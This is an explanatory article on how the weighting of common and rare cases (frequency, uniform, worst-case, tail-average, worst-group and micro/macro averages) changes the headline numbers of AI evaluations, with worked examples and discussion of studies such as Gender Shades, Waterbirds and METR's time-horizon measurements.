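# How the weighting of rare cases changes what an AI evaluation reports

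## How many scores become one number

An AI evaluation tests how an AI system behaves. Evaluators give the system a set of tasks, questions or prompts, score each result, and usually combine the scores into one headline number, such as 88% of questions answered correctly or harmful answers to 0.2% of requests. To combine the scores, they have to decide how much each one counts. This decision hardly matters if the system performs about equally well on everything. If it performs well on common cases but badly on a rare one, the same results can produce a reassuring or an alarming number, depending on how much the rare case counts.

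Uneven performance is fairly common. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) measured how evenly language models perform across the subdomains of 19 benchmarks (standard test sets for comparing systems). Evenness varied considerably between benchmarks, and where performance was uneven, the overall score was more likely to overstate a model's general competence.

### Units, scores and weights

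A unit is whatever receives its own score before anyone combines the scores. It can be a single prompt, a task, a school subject, a group of people, or a feature (one direction in a model's internal activity, which ideally stands for one recognizable concept). Write $s_i$ for the score of unit $i$ and $w_i$ for its weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and the headline number is the weighted average

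$$S = \sum_i w_i s_i .$$

Most of the scores below are failure rates, so lower is better.

A frequency-weighted average sets $w_i = p_i$, where $p_i$ is unit $i$'s share of all cases. A uniform average over $n$ units sets every weight to $1/n$, however rare the unit. The worst-case score is the score of the unit on which the system does worst, which is the largest $s_i$ when the scores are failure rates. It puts all the weight on that one unit, which may differ between systems.

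Frequency weighting and uniform weighting are two settings of one dial. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, needed a way to average the quality of language technology over some 6,500 languages, a few with hundreds of millions of speakers and many with very few. They made each language's weight proportional to its number of speakers raised to a power. In the notation used here, with $t$ as the weight exponent,

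$$w_i = \frac{p_i^{\,t}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,t}} .$$

At $t = 1$, the weights equal the frequencies. At $t = 0$, every $p_i^{\,t}$ equals 1, so all units count the same. In between, rare units get more weight than their frequency would give them, but still less than common units. For example, at $t = 0.5$, a unit 100 times as common as another has 10 times its weight.

Most of the technologies that Blasi and colleagues examined scored substantially better at $t = 1$ than at $t = 0$. Question-answering benchmarks covered at most 17 languages, so even perfect answers in all 17 would give a uniform average of about 0.3% if the other languages count as zero. The exponent also changed which languages looked most in need of work. Near $t = 1$, Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish ranked first. As $t$ fell, languages such as Amharic and Yoruba moved up, followed by small ones such as North Sami and Warlpiri. Which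 ranking is right depends on whether each speaker or each language should count equally.

### Two systems, opposite verdicts

Suppose a company has to choose between two systems, A and B, and knows how often each fails on three kinds of request.

| Kind of request | Share of traffic | A fails on | B fails on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 94% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Occasional | 5.9% | 1% | 1% |
| Rare | 0.1% | 40% | 2% |

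With frequency weights, A's score is 0.94 × 0.1% + 0.059 × 1% + 0.001 × 40% = 0.094% + 0.059% + 0.040%, or about 0.19%. B's score is 0.282% + 0.059% + 0.002%, or about 0.34%, so A fails a little more than half as often as B. With uniform weights, A scores (0.1% + 1% + 40%) / 3 = 13.7% and B scores (0.3% + 1% + 2%) / 3 = 1.1%. The worst-case scores are 40% for A and 2% for B. A is therefore better with frequency weights, while B is better with uniform weights and in the worst case.

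All of these figures are correct. In a million requests, A would fail about 1,930 times and B about 3,430 times, so A's failure rate on ordinary traffic would be far below 13.7%. But A would fail on 400 of the 1,000 rare requests, and B on 20. Whether A is worse overall depends on how much harm each failure does, which a count of failures doesn't include.

The ranking reverses well before the weights become equal. Both systems fail on 1% of occasional requests, so those requests cancel out of the comparison. A is better by 0.2 percentage points on common requests and worse by 38 points on rare ones, so the two systems tie when common requests weigh 190 times as much as rare ones. In real traffic the ratio is 940 to 1. Solving $940^t = 190$ gives $t \approx 0.77$, and B is ahead at every lower $t$. At $t = 0.5$, the scores are 1.29% for A and 0.48% for B.

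A reversal like this can happen only if each system beats the other on at least one kind of request. If A did at least as well as B on every kind, no choice of weights could give A a lower overall score than B.

### The tail average

The worst-case score can rest on very little data. A test of 10,000 requests in the proportions above would contain about 10 rare ones, and B, with its true failure rate of 2% on them, would pass all 10 about 82% of the time. The tail average, called conditional value at risk (CVaR) in finance, is less extreme. It is the average score over the worst-scoring fraction $\alpha$ of cases. It equals the ordinary frequency-weighted average when $\alpha$ is 100% and approaches the worst-case score as $\alpha$ shrinks.

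If every request in the example has the failure rate of its kind and $\alpha$ = 1%, the worst 1% of traffic consists of all the rare requests, which are 0.1% of traffic, and enough occasional ones to make up the other 0.9%. A's tail average is (0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 1%) / 1 = 4.9%, and B's is 1.1%. B's tail average is lower than A's for any $\alpha$ below 25%.

The tail average also equals the highest failure rate an opponent could cause by changing the mix of requests without multiplying any kind's share by more than $1/\alpha$. This makes it useful when future traffic is uncertain. With $\alpha$ = 1%, the limit is a factor of 100. The opponent raises rare requests from 0.1% to 10% of traffic, fills the remaining 90% with occasional requests, and drops the common ones. A then fails on 0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 1% = 4.9%, the same as the tail average. The two always match because the opponent's best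 strategy is to raise the worst kind of request to its limit, then the next worst, until the shares add up to 100%, and this selects the worst $\alpha$ of the original cases. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) contains the identity for a finite list of cases, and *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) uses it for systems that learn from rewards.

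In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) describe the tail average as the worst average result among all subpopulations that make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data, including those nobody thought to name in advance. They suggest two ways to deal with $\alpha$. One is to base it on the size of a group that matters. In data on dosing the blood thinner warfarin, they set $\alpha$ = 5% because the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5% of the data. The other is to fix the highest acceptable failure rate and find the smallest $\alpha$ at which the model meets it. If the limit in the example is 2%, B meets it for every mix of these requests, while A meets it only for subpopulations of at least 3.9% of traffic.

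The guarantee does not cover kinds of requests that never appear in the data, which matters for rare behavior. Their share is zero, and multiplying it by 100 still gives zero, so the tail average omits them too.

The result also depends on what counts as a case. If each answer is its own case, scored 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the tail average is the overall failure rate divided by $\alpha$, capped at 100%. At $\alpha$ = 1%, this is 19.3% for A and 34.3% for B, so A is ahead again. The measure can show A's weakness only if each case is a kind of request, scored by its average failure rate. Li and colleagues do this kind of averaging by first estimating the expected loss for each combination of chosen attributes, such as age and race.

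The capped opponent is one example of distributionally robust optimization, in which a planner lists the distributions of cases that might turn out to be the real one and judges each decision by its worst average over the list. A list containing only today's traffic gives the frequency-weighted average, and one containing every possible mix of the units gives the worst-case score. Chen, Shi and Soh (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*, prove that minimizing CVaR and minimizing the loss of the worst group are both special cases of a single distributionally robust formulation.

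Ranking real systems by their tail average does not always change the order much. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used three AI judges to rate the harm in eleven language models' answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts, and compared each model's mean harm score with its average over the worst 5% of prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher tail average (3.78 against 3.50). None of the other 54 pairs of models changed order. The paper presents the tail as separating models far more sharply than the mean does, which is true of absolute differences but not of ratios. The highest tail average is about 5 times the lowest, while the highest mean is nearly 14 times the lowest.

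### Choosing cases sets weights

An evaluator who never thinks about weights still sets them by choosing what goes into the test. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, covers 57 subjects. The version that *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) analyzes leaves out one miscellaneous subject, and the rest have between 91 and 1,534 questions each, with a median of 173. A plain average over the 13,232 questions counts every question equally, so it is frequency-weighted over subjects, with each subject's weight proportional to its number of questions in the test. The largest subject gets 11.6% of the weight and the smallest 0.7%, whereas a uniform average over subjects would give each 1.8%.

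Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues point out in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) that averaging items equally treats every item as equally valuable, and that AI companies then invest in whatever raises the average. They describe both the choice of items and their weighting as design decisions.

Inclusion may even be the larger of the two. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that held 4,576 models. The top model changed in 38% of the draws, though in only 12% when the weights stayed close to equal. Choosing which benchmarks to include affected the ranking more than choosing their weights. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, order the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96, so an equal average in effect counts one ability twice. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro,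 the leader fell to fourth place. (Arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two has much the same effect in the model of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).)

"Frequency" can therefore mean a unit's share of the test set or its share of real use, and the two may be unrelated. Suppose the company tests A on 300 prompts, 100 of each kind. The average failure rate over prompts is about 13.7%, which is 71 times the rate in real use. This average is frequency-weighted by share of the test set, but it is also a uniform average over kinds of request, because each kind has the same number of prompts.

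*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) proposes replacing a benchmark's weights with deployment weights, which an evaluator would estimate from usage logs. Weights estimated for one setting may not apply to another. Chatbot Arena, where members of the public submit prompts and vote on the answers, is closer to real use than a fixed exam, but its prompts reflect the people who visit it.

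Gans's theory also contains a useful warning against assuming that uniform weighting is the stricter choice. He compares a system's knowledge to a bridge with one span of 2 meters and one of 8 meters, where long spans are the dangerous ones. The average span is 5 meters. Someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long span, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 meters. A benchmark with one question per span would make the bridge look safer than it feels to cross. In the example of A and B the error runs the other way, because there the failures sit in the smallest category. The general rule is

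$$\sum_i p_i s_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i = n \,\mathrm{Cov}(p, s),$$

where the covariance runs over units. Frequency weighting gives the higher failure rate when failures go with common units, and the lower one when they go with rare units. Gans assumes that the regions where a system knows least take up the most use. Whether a real system fits that pattern is something to measure.

### Micro and macro averages

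Machine-learning papers usually call frequency weighting micro averaging and uniform weighting macro averaging. A micro average pools all the individual decisions and computes one score, so each class counts in proportion to its share of the test set. A macro average computes a score for each class and then takes the plain mean, so every class counts equally. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 100 items in classes of 50, 30 and 20, of which a classifier gets 45, 25 and 10 right. The micro average is 80 out of 100, or 80.0%. The three classes score 90.0%, 83.3% and 50.0%, so the macro average is 74.4%.

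These figures are recalls, the share of each class's items that the classifier gets right. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) interprets macro recall as the chance of a correct answer on a random item from a randomly chosen class. Macro recall does not change if one class becomes more common, as long as the classifier's accuracy within each class stays the same.

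By contrast, precision, the share of a class's predictions that are correct, depends on the mix of classes in the test set. If one class grows, more of its items are wrongly labeled as another class, which lowers that other class's precision even though the classifier has not changed. Macro precision therefore also depends on the mix, because class frequency affects the per-class scores before they are averaged. Opitz found that papers often justify a macro metric by mentioning imbalanced classes, without explaining what the metric is meant to do about the imbalance.

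The choice between micro and macro averaging sometimes makes almost no difference. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) compared 40 AI models of DNA on 100 tasks in 13 categories. The two averages ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.988, even though rankings varied sharply from one category to another. One likely reason is that the two averages weight the tasks fairly similarly. With 100 tasks in 13 categories, no category can have more than 88 times as many tasks as another, and the real imbalance is probably much smaller. In the example of A and B, by comparison, common requests outnumber rare ones by 940 to 1.

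## Groups: high average accuracy with one group failing

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group of people or images, which makes it the worst-case score calculated across groups. Much of its use in machine learning goes back to three studies of image classifiers from 2018 and 2019.

### Where worst-group scoring came from

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial services that label a face as male or female. About 80% and 86% of the people in two existing face benchmarks had lighter skin, so they assembled a more balanced set: photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist classified the skin types. The services made these errors:

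| Service | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

Photo quality differed between countries, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at South Africa alone, where it was consistent. Microsoft's system made errors there only on darker-skinned women, misclassifying 23.8% of them.

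Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set but 4.4% of IJB-A, one of the older benchmarks. If the error rate in each group stayed the same, IJB-A's mix would lower Microsoft's overall error from 6.3% to 2.2% and IBM's from 12.1% to 5.1%. The worst-group error rates would not change. Microsoft would have a lower overall error than IBM under any weighting of the four combinations of sex and skin type, because its error was lower in each one.

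Those groups were easy to name in advance. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found one that nobody had labeled, in a model that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. Oakden-Rayner then labeled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was visible.

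The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases already treated with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random image with the condition above a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless, so the model did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. A hospital that wanted early warning would use the model mainly on people without a drain, but they were only 20% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set. The test set therefore gives most weight to the cases that matter less for that purpose.

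In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds and controlled the size of each group. They pasted birds cut from photographs onto pictures of land or water. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, leaving 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

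A classifier trained in the ordinary way averaged 97.3% accuracy on test images but only 60.0% in its worst group. The gap was larger when the task was to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities (94.8% on average, 41.1% in the worst group) and smaller when it was to judge whether one sentence follows from another (82.5% and 65.7%).

Sagawa and colleagues also trained models to minimize the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. This helped little until they added measures to keep the models from memorizing the training images. In their final comparison on Waterbirds, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% and lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%.

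### How a model learns the background

Ordinary training reduces the average error over the training images, so each group counts in proportion to its size. A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever there is water would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%, and wrong on the other 240. Water is also easier to detect than the shape of a bird. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) explains that when several cues predict the answer, neural networks tend to pick up the simple ones.

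Once the model relies on the background, most images cause little error and have little further effect on training. The remaining error comes mainly from the 240 exceptions. The model could remove it by learning to tell the birds apart, but a large network can also memorize 240 images one by one. Either way, it reaches a perfect training score, as the Waterbirds classifier did in every group.

Memorizing training images does not help the model classify new ones. When a new image shows a waterbird on land, the background suggests "landbird", and the model is right only if what it has learned about birds outweighs the background. It must have learned something about birds, because it scored 60% in this group, where relying on the background alone would score 0%.

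Two experiments fit this account. Sagawa and colleagues trained a model in the ordinary way but with a strong penalty on large weights, which makes memorizing harder. The model got only 35.7% of the worst group's training images and 21.3% of its test images right, while average test accuracy was still 95.7%. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) blurred the training images and showed them to a fully trained model again. The model changed its answer on about 70% of the images in the two small groups, but on only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Blurring would have this effect if the model had memorized answers that depend on fine details of particular images.

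Kumar then used the blur test to improve the model without any group labels. Within each class, he put the images on which the model's answer changed into a separate group, then retrained the model so that all four groups appeared equally often. The sorting was rough, since the test flagged 462 images and only 169 of them were among the 240 real exceptions. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when he balanced the true groups.

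His results for each group make it possible to average the same three models in different ways:

| Weighting of the four groups | Ordinary training | Rebalanced without labels | Rebalanced with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the training set | 97.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% |
| Shares of the test set | 85.8% | 88.9% | 92.3% |
| Uniform | 82.1% | 88.3% | 91.1% |
| Worst group only | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |

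Ordinary training does best only in the top row, the row a developer would see after testing on data that resembles the training set. Kumar used one dataset and one training run per model, so the 5-point difference between the two repairs is much less certain than the 23-point gain.

### Models that are best on average and worse on a subset

People choosing among models usually take the one with the best test results and hope it will also be best in a new setting. This works on many benchmarks, because models that are more accurate on familiar data also tend to be more accurate on data from elsewhere. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the new-setting test data for subsets where this relation reverses, so that models with higher accuracy on the original data tend to have lower accuracy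 on the subset. They trained hundreds or thousands of models for each benchmark and counted a correlation of −0.3 or below as a reversal.

The range of 6–75% refers to the share of each benchmark's new-setting data that falls in the largest subset with a reversed correlation. In PACS, where models have to recognize objects in sketches after training on other styles of picture, that subset contained 250 of 3,929 images (6%). For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, it contained 55,000 of 71,433 images. The paper's dataset summary gives this share as 75%, although the division comes to 77%.

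Jarvis's MIT news article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes coauthor Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that the model with the best average could rank last on 6–75% of the data from a new setting. This overstates what the range shows, because a correlation of −0.3 is a weak tendency across many models, and the top model need not come last. The tendency was clearer on the chest X-rays, where the correlation was −0.60 on the subset and 0.86 on all the images. For both correlations to hold, the better models must be ahead on the remaining 23% of images by at least roughly three times as much as they are behind on the subset.

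A search through many possible subsets could find a reversal by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets using some of the models and measured the correlations on others. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most often misclassified images had correlations near zero, so image difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The reversal weakened but did not disappear when the two sets of models had different architectures.

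It did disappear for vision-language models, general-purpose systems with no specific training on these tasks. Their correlations on the same subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because the original and new data may both have been unfamiliar to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

### The lowest of many noisy scores

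Reporting only the lowest group score can make a system appear to fail one group when it serves all of them equally well, because scores from small samples vary by chance. Suppose a system has a true accuracy of 90% in each of 50 groups, and an evaluator tests each group on 20 cases. Any given group has a 4.3% chance of scoring 75% or lower. The chance that at least one of the 50 groups scores that low is $1 - 0.957^{50}$, or 89%. The lowest score will be 75% about 46% of the time and 70% about 32% of the time.

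If $\hat{s}_g$ is the observed accuracy of group $g$ and $s_g$ its true accuracy, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_g \hat{s}_g\Big] \le \min_g s_g .$$

The lowest accuracy observed in any group is, on average, below the true accuracy of the worst group. This bias grows with the number of groups and shrinks with the number of cases in each, so a system tested on many small groups will tend to look worse than an equally good one tested on a few large groups.

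Chance is unlikely to explain the high error rate for darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades*, which compared only four groups and included about 270 of these women. The 95% interval for the error rate of Microsoft's gender classifier on this group runs from about 16% to 26%, far above the classifier's overall error rate of 6.3%.

When there are more and smaller groups, the obvious remedy is to test more cases from the small ones. With 200 cases per group, the lowest of the 50 scores in the example would typically be about 85%. Sagawa and colleagues did something similar by giving the Waterbirds test set equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and water, then weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training data when they computed the average. They could do this because they made the images themselves, but they had no way to produce more of the rare cases for real photographs.

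Evaluators can also report an interval for each group, but it has to allow for the number of groups. Dividing the usual 5% error allowance among 50 groups leaves 0.1% for each. A group would then have to score 12 out of 20 or lower before the evaluator could conclude that its true accuracy is below 90%. This prevents most false alarms but misses real failures. A group with a true accuracy of 60% would score that low only 58% of the time.

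A third option is shrinkage, which moves each group's score toward the overall mean $\bar{s}$, and moves it further when the group has less data:

$$\tilde{s}_g = \bar{s} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_g^2}\,(\hat{s}_g - \bar{s}).$$

Here $\tau$ is the spread of true accuracies between groups and $\sigma_g$ is the sampling error of group $g$. If $\tau$ is 5 percentage points and the mean is 90%, a group that scores 70% on 20 cases gets an estimate of 83%. With 200 cases, it gets 73%. Shrinkage usually makes the estimates more accurate overall, but it assumes that the groups are broadly alike. It therefore overestimates the accuracy of a small group that fails for a reason of its own, which is a problem when the purpose is to find such groups. In a safety test, it is better to treat a low score on 20 cases as a reason to collect more.

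Developers can choose the wrong model if they judge models by their accuracy on very small groups. Delzer and Bender compared five methods for correcting models that rely on misleading cues. For four of their five datasets, they used only 800 images for training and 200 for validation, which is the step where settings are chosen. The smallest groups had 8 training images and 2 validation images, and Delzer and Bender found that this made the choice of models and settings unreliable.

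With four groups, one answer on a two-image group changes the average group accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. A model with a true accuracy of 50% on that group gets both images right a quarter of the time, so about five of 20 such models would have a perfect score on it. Choosing the model with the highest average therefore favors lucky models, and theَ winning score overstates how well the chosen one will do. Sagawa and colleagues had also balanced their validation set, and warned that tuning would be noisier without that balance.

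### Groups nobody has labeled

A worst-group score covers only the groups that somebody has defined. The tail average of Li and colleagues also covers subgroups that nobody defined, but only if they can be distinguished using the recorded attributes. For example, hospital records may not show which patients had a chest drain.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such groups. In the first, experts list the relevant subtypes beforehand and label the test set accordingly. This showed that a model that found 98.1% of all hip fractures found only 90.0% of the subtle ones, though there were only 38 of those. This method misses any subtype the experts don't think to list. In the second, experts look for patterns in the model's errors, which is how the chest-drain problem was found, but they may overlook a rare pattern.

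The third way is to use an algorithm to cluster the cases by the model's internal representation of them, then compare error rates between clusters. This worked fairly well for pneumothorax, where 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, against 84% in the low-error cluster. On X-rays of bones and joints, the clusters barely separated the subtypes that the researchers already knew about. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives one possible reason for such failures. Training encourages a network to ignore details that don't matter for its task, such as how a machine produced the image, so its internal representation may not contain what distinguishes the failing group. Delzer and Bender also found that an automated tool for discovering groups worked poorly when the groups were very unequal in size.

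A recorded attribute can also stand in for an unrecorded one. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax models perform differently on men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) traces much of that gap to chest drains, which were not equally common in the two sexes. The gap was statistically significant in the original data but not after the researchers balanced the presence of drains. Reporting accuracy by sex would have revealed the gap but not its cause. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same mix of findings and labels for every demographic group to reduce this kind of confusion.

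Labels can be useful even when inexact. On the celebrity photographs, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label for sex with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, to produce 64 groups. Training to do well on the worst of these groups gave 78.9% accuracy in the worst of the original four, compared with 86.7% using the correct label and 37.8% with ordinary training.

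## Tasks: benchmark averages and METR's time horizon

Most language-model benchmarks report an average over tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, summarizes its results as a length of time instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. The horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work, and models usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people.

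### How METR calculates a horizon

In March 2026, METR's suite had about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks against the clock and estimates the length of the others. A model attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

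$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (\ell/h)^{\beta}}$$

$P$ is the predicted chance of success, $\ell$ is the task's length in human time, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, if $h$ = 4 hours and $\beta$ = 0.7, the model should succeed on 73% of one-hour tasks and 27% of 16-hour tasks.

METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and each task has a weight in this calculation. For a curve of this type, the best fit always satisfies

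$$\sum_i w_i P_i = \sum_i w_i s_i ,$$

where $s_i$ is the model's success rate on task $i$. The right-hand side is an ordinary weighted average score. If $\beta$ were the same for every model, the horizon would just be that average converted into hours. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, tried this. Its author fixed $\beta$ at 0.7, used only each model's overall accuracy, and still found that horizons grew exponentially. A METR employee replied that the trend doesn't depend on the choice of curve. It arises because task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' average scores have risen at a roughly steady rate.

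### The square root of family size

METR's tasks come in about 80 families of similar tasks, with between 1 and 20 tasks in each. A model that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so counting them all fully would give one skill too much influence. METR gives each task a weight equal to its family's size to the power −1/2. A family of $n$ tasks then has a total weight of $n \times n^{-1/2} = \sqrt{n}$, which is a weight exponent of 1/2 over families. For three families of 1, 4 and 25 tasks (the last is larger than any in METR's suite), the weights are:

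| Family size | Weight per task | Total weight | Share at $t$ = 1 (tasks equal) | Share at $t$ = 1/2 (METR) | Share at $t$ = 0 (families equal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.3% | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2 | 13.3% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| 25 | 1/5 | 5 | 83.3% | 62.5% | 33.3% |

If a model succeeded on 90% of attempts in the single-task family, 60% in the family of 4 tasks and 20% in the family of 25, its average would be 28% with all tasks weighted equally, 39% with METR's weights and 57% with all families weighted equally.

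The right exponent depends on how similar the tasks in a family are. If results within a family have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ tasks carry as much information about a model's average success as $n / (1 + (n-1)\rho)$ unrelated ones. This equals $\sqrt{n}$ when $\rho = 1/(\sqrt{n}+1)$, which is 1/3 for a family of 4 and 1/6 for a family of 25. The square root is therefore reasonable for moderately similar tasks, but it gives too little weight to unrelated tasks and too much to near-copies.

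METR found that dropping the family weights changed its time horizon results by less than 10%. Dropping them would change a plain average whenever large families were easier or harder than small ones, but the horizon comes from a fitted curve that already accounts for task length. Apart from noise, the weights affect the horizon only to the extent that large families are unusually easy or hard for their length.

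### How far the estimates move

Other choices matter more. In March 2026, METR recalculated its horizons under several different assumptions, focusing mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time (11 hours 59 minutes).

| Change | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| A different sample of tasks | often up to 2 times longer or shorter | not given separately |
| Another success curve | down by up to 35% for recent models | up by up to 100% |
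| Private tasks only | down 40% for Opus 4.6, within 5–10% for most others | down for most recent models |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | down about 30% for frontier models (plausibly 0–60%) | up about 20% (plausibly 0–50%) |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | down 10–15% for recent models | smaller effect |
| No family weights | less than 10% | less than 10% |

The 40% drop comes from very few tasks. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, which covers machine-learning research. Opus 4.6 did far better on these than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is good at this kind of optimization problem. Either way, removing a few dozen tasks changed the horizon of Opus 4.6 at least four times as much as removing the family weights from every task in the suite. In the opening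 section's six-benchmark leaderboard, the choice of which benchmarks to include also mattered more than how they were weighted.

The choice of curve can even make a model's time horizon fall when its results improve. METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This can't happen with a weighted average, but it can with the fitted curve because the fit penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A failure adds $-\ln(0.1) = 2.3$ to the penalty where the curve predicts 90% success, but $-\ln(0.001) = 6.9$ where it predicts 99.9%. A few failures on very easy tasks therefore flatten the whole curve. Because there are no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the curve at long durations, a flatter curve crosses 50% later. The way the fit scores errors thus acts as a second set of weights, and rare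 failures on easy tasks can have more influence than the weights METR chose deliberately.

Changing the task suite also changed the estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31. The horizon of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, so the ratio between them grew from 16 to 59. Most new estimates stayed within the old confidence intervals, but those were wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that even with the larger suite, Opus 4.6's interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had measured human completion times.

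The estimated growth rate of time horizons is less sensitive to changes in the analysis than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in how long humans take on tasks through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could shift them by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the doubling time, but replacing tasks can affect old and new models differently. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, replacing tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days.

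The same proportional increase in time horizon can also require different amounts of improvement in a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

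By May 2026, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on November 20. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A headline number that combined coding with evaluation design would depend heavily on the weight given to each. METR had already found horizons 40–100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen than for software tasks.

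### Horizons at 80% and 99% reliability

A model that fails half the time is of little use for work where mistakes are costly or hard to notice. The same curve gives the horizon at any success rate $q$:

$$h_q = h \left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$, where $h$ is the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.6.

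Both horizons come from one curve with two parameters, so they are not separate measurements. METR explained nine months after the original paper that a model can get a lower 80% horizon by improving on tasks it usually fails, because the improvement flattens its curve. Several of the alternatives above moved the two horizons in opposite directions for the same reason.

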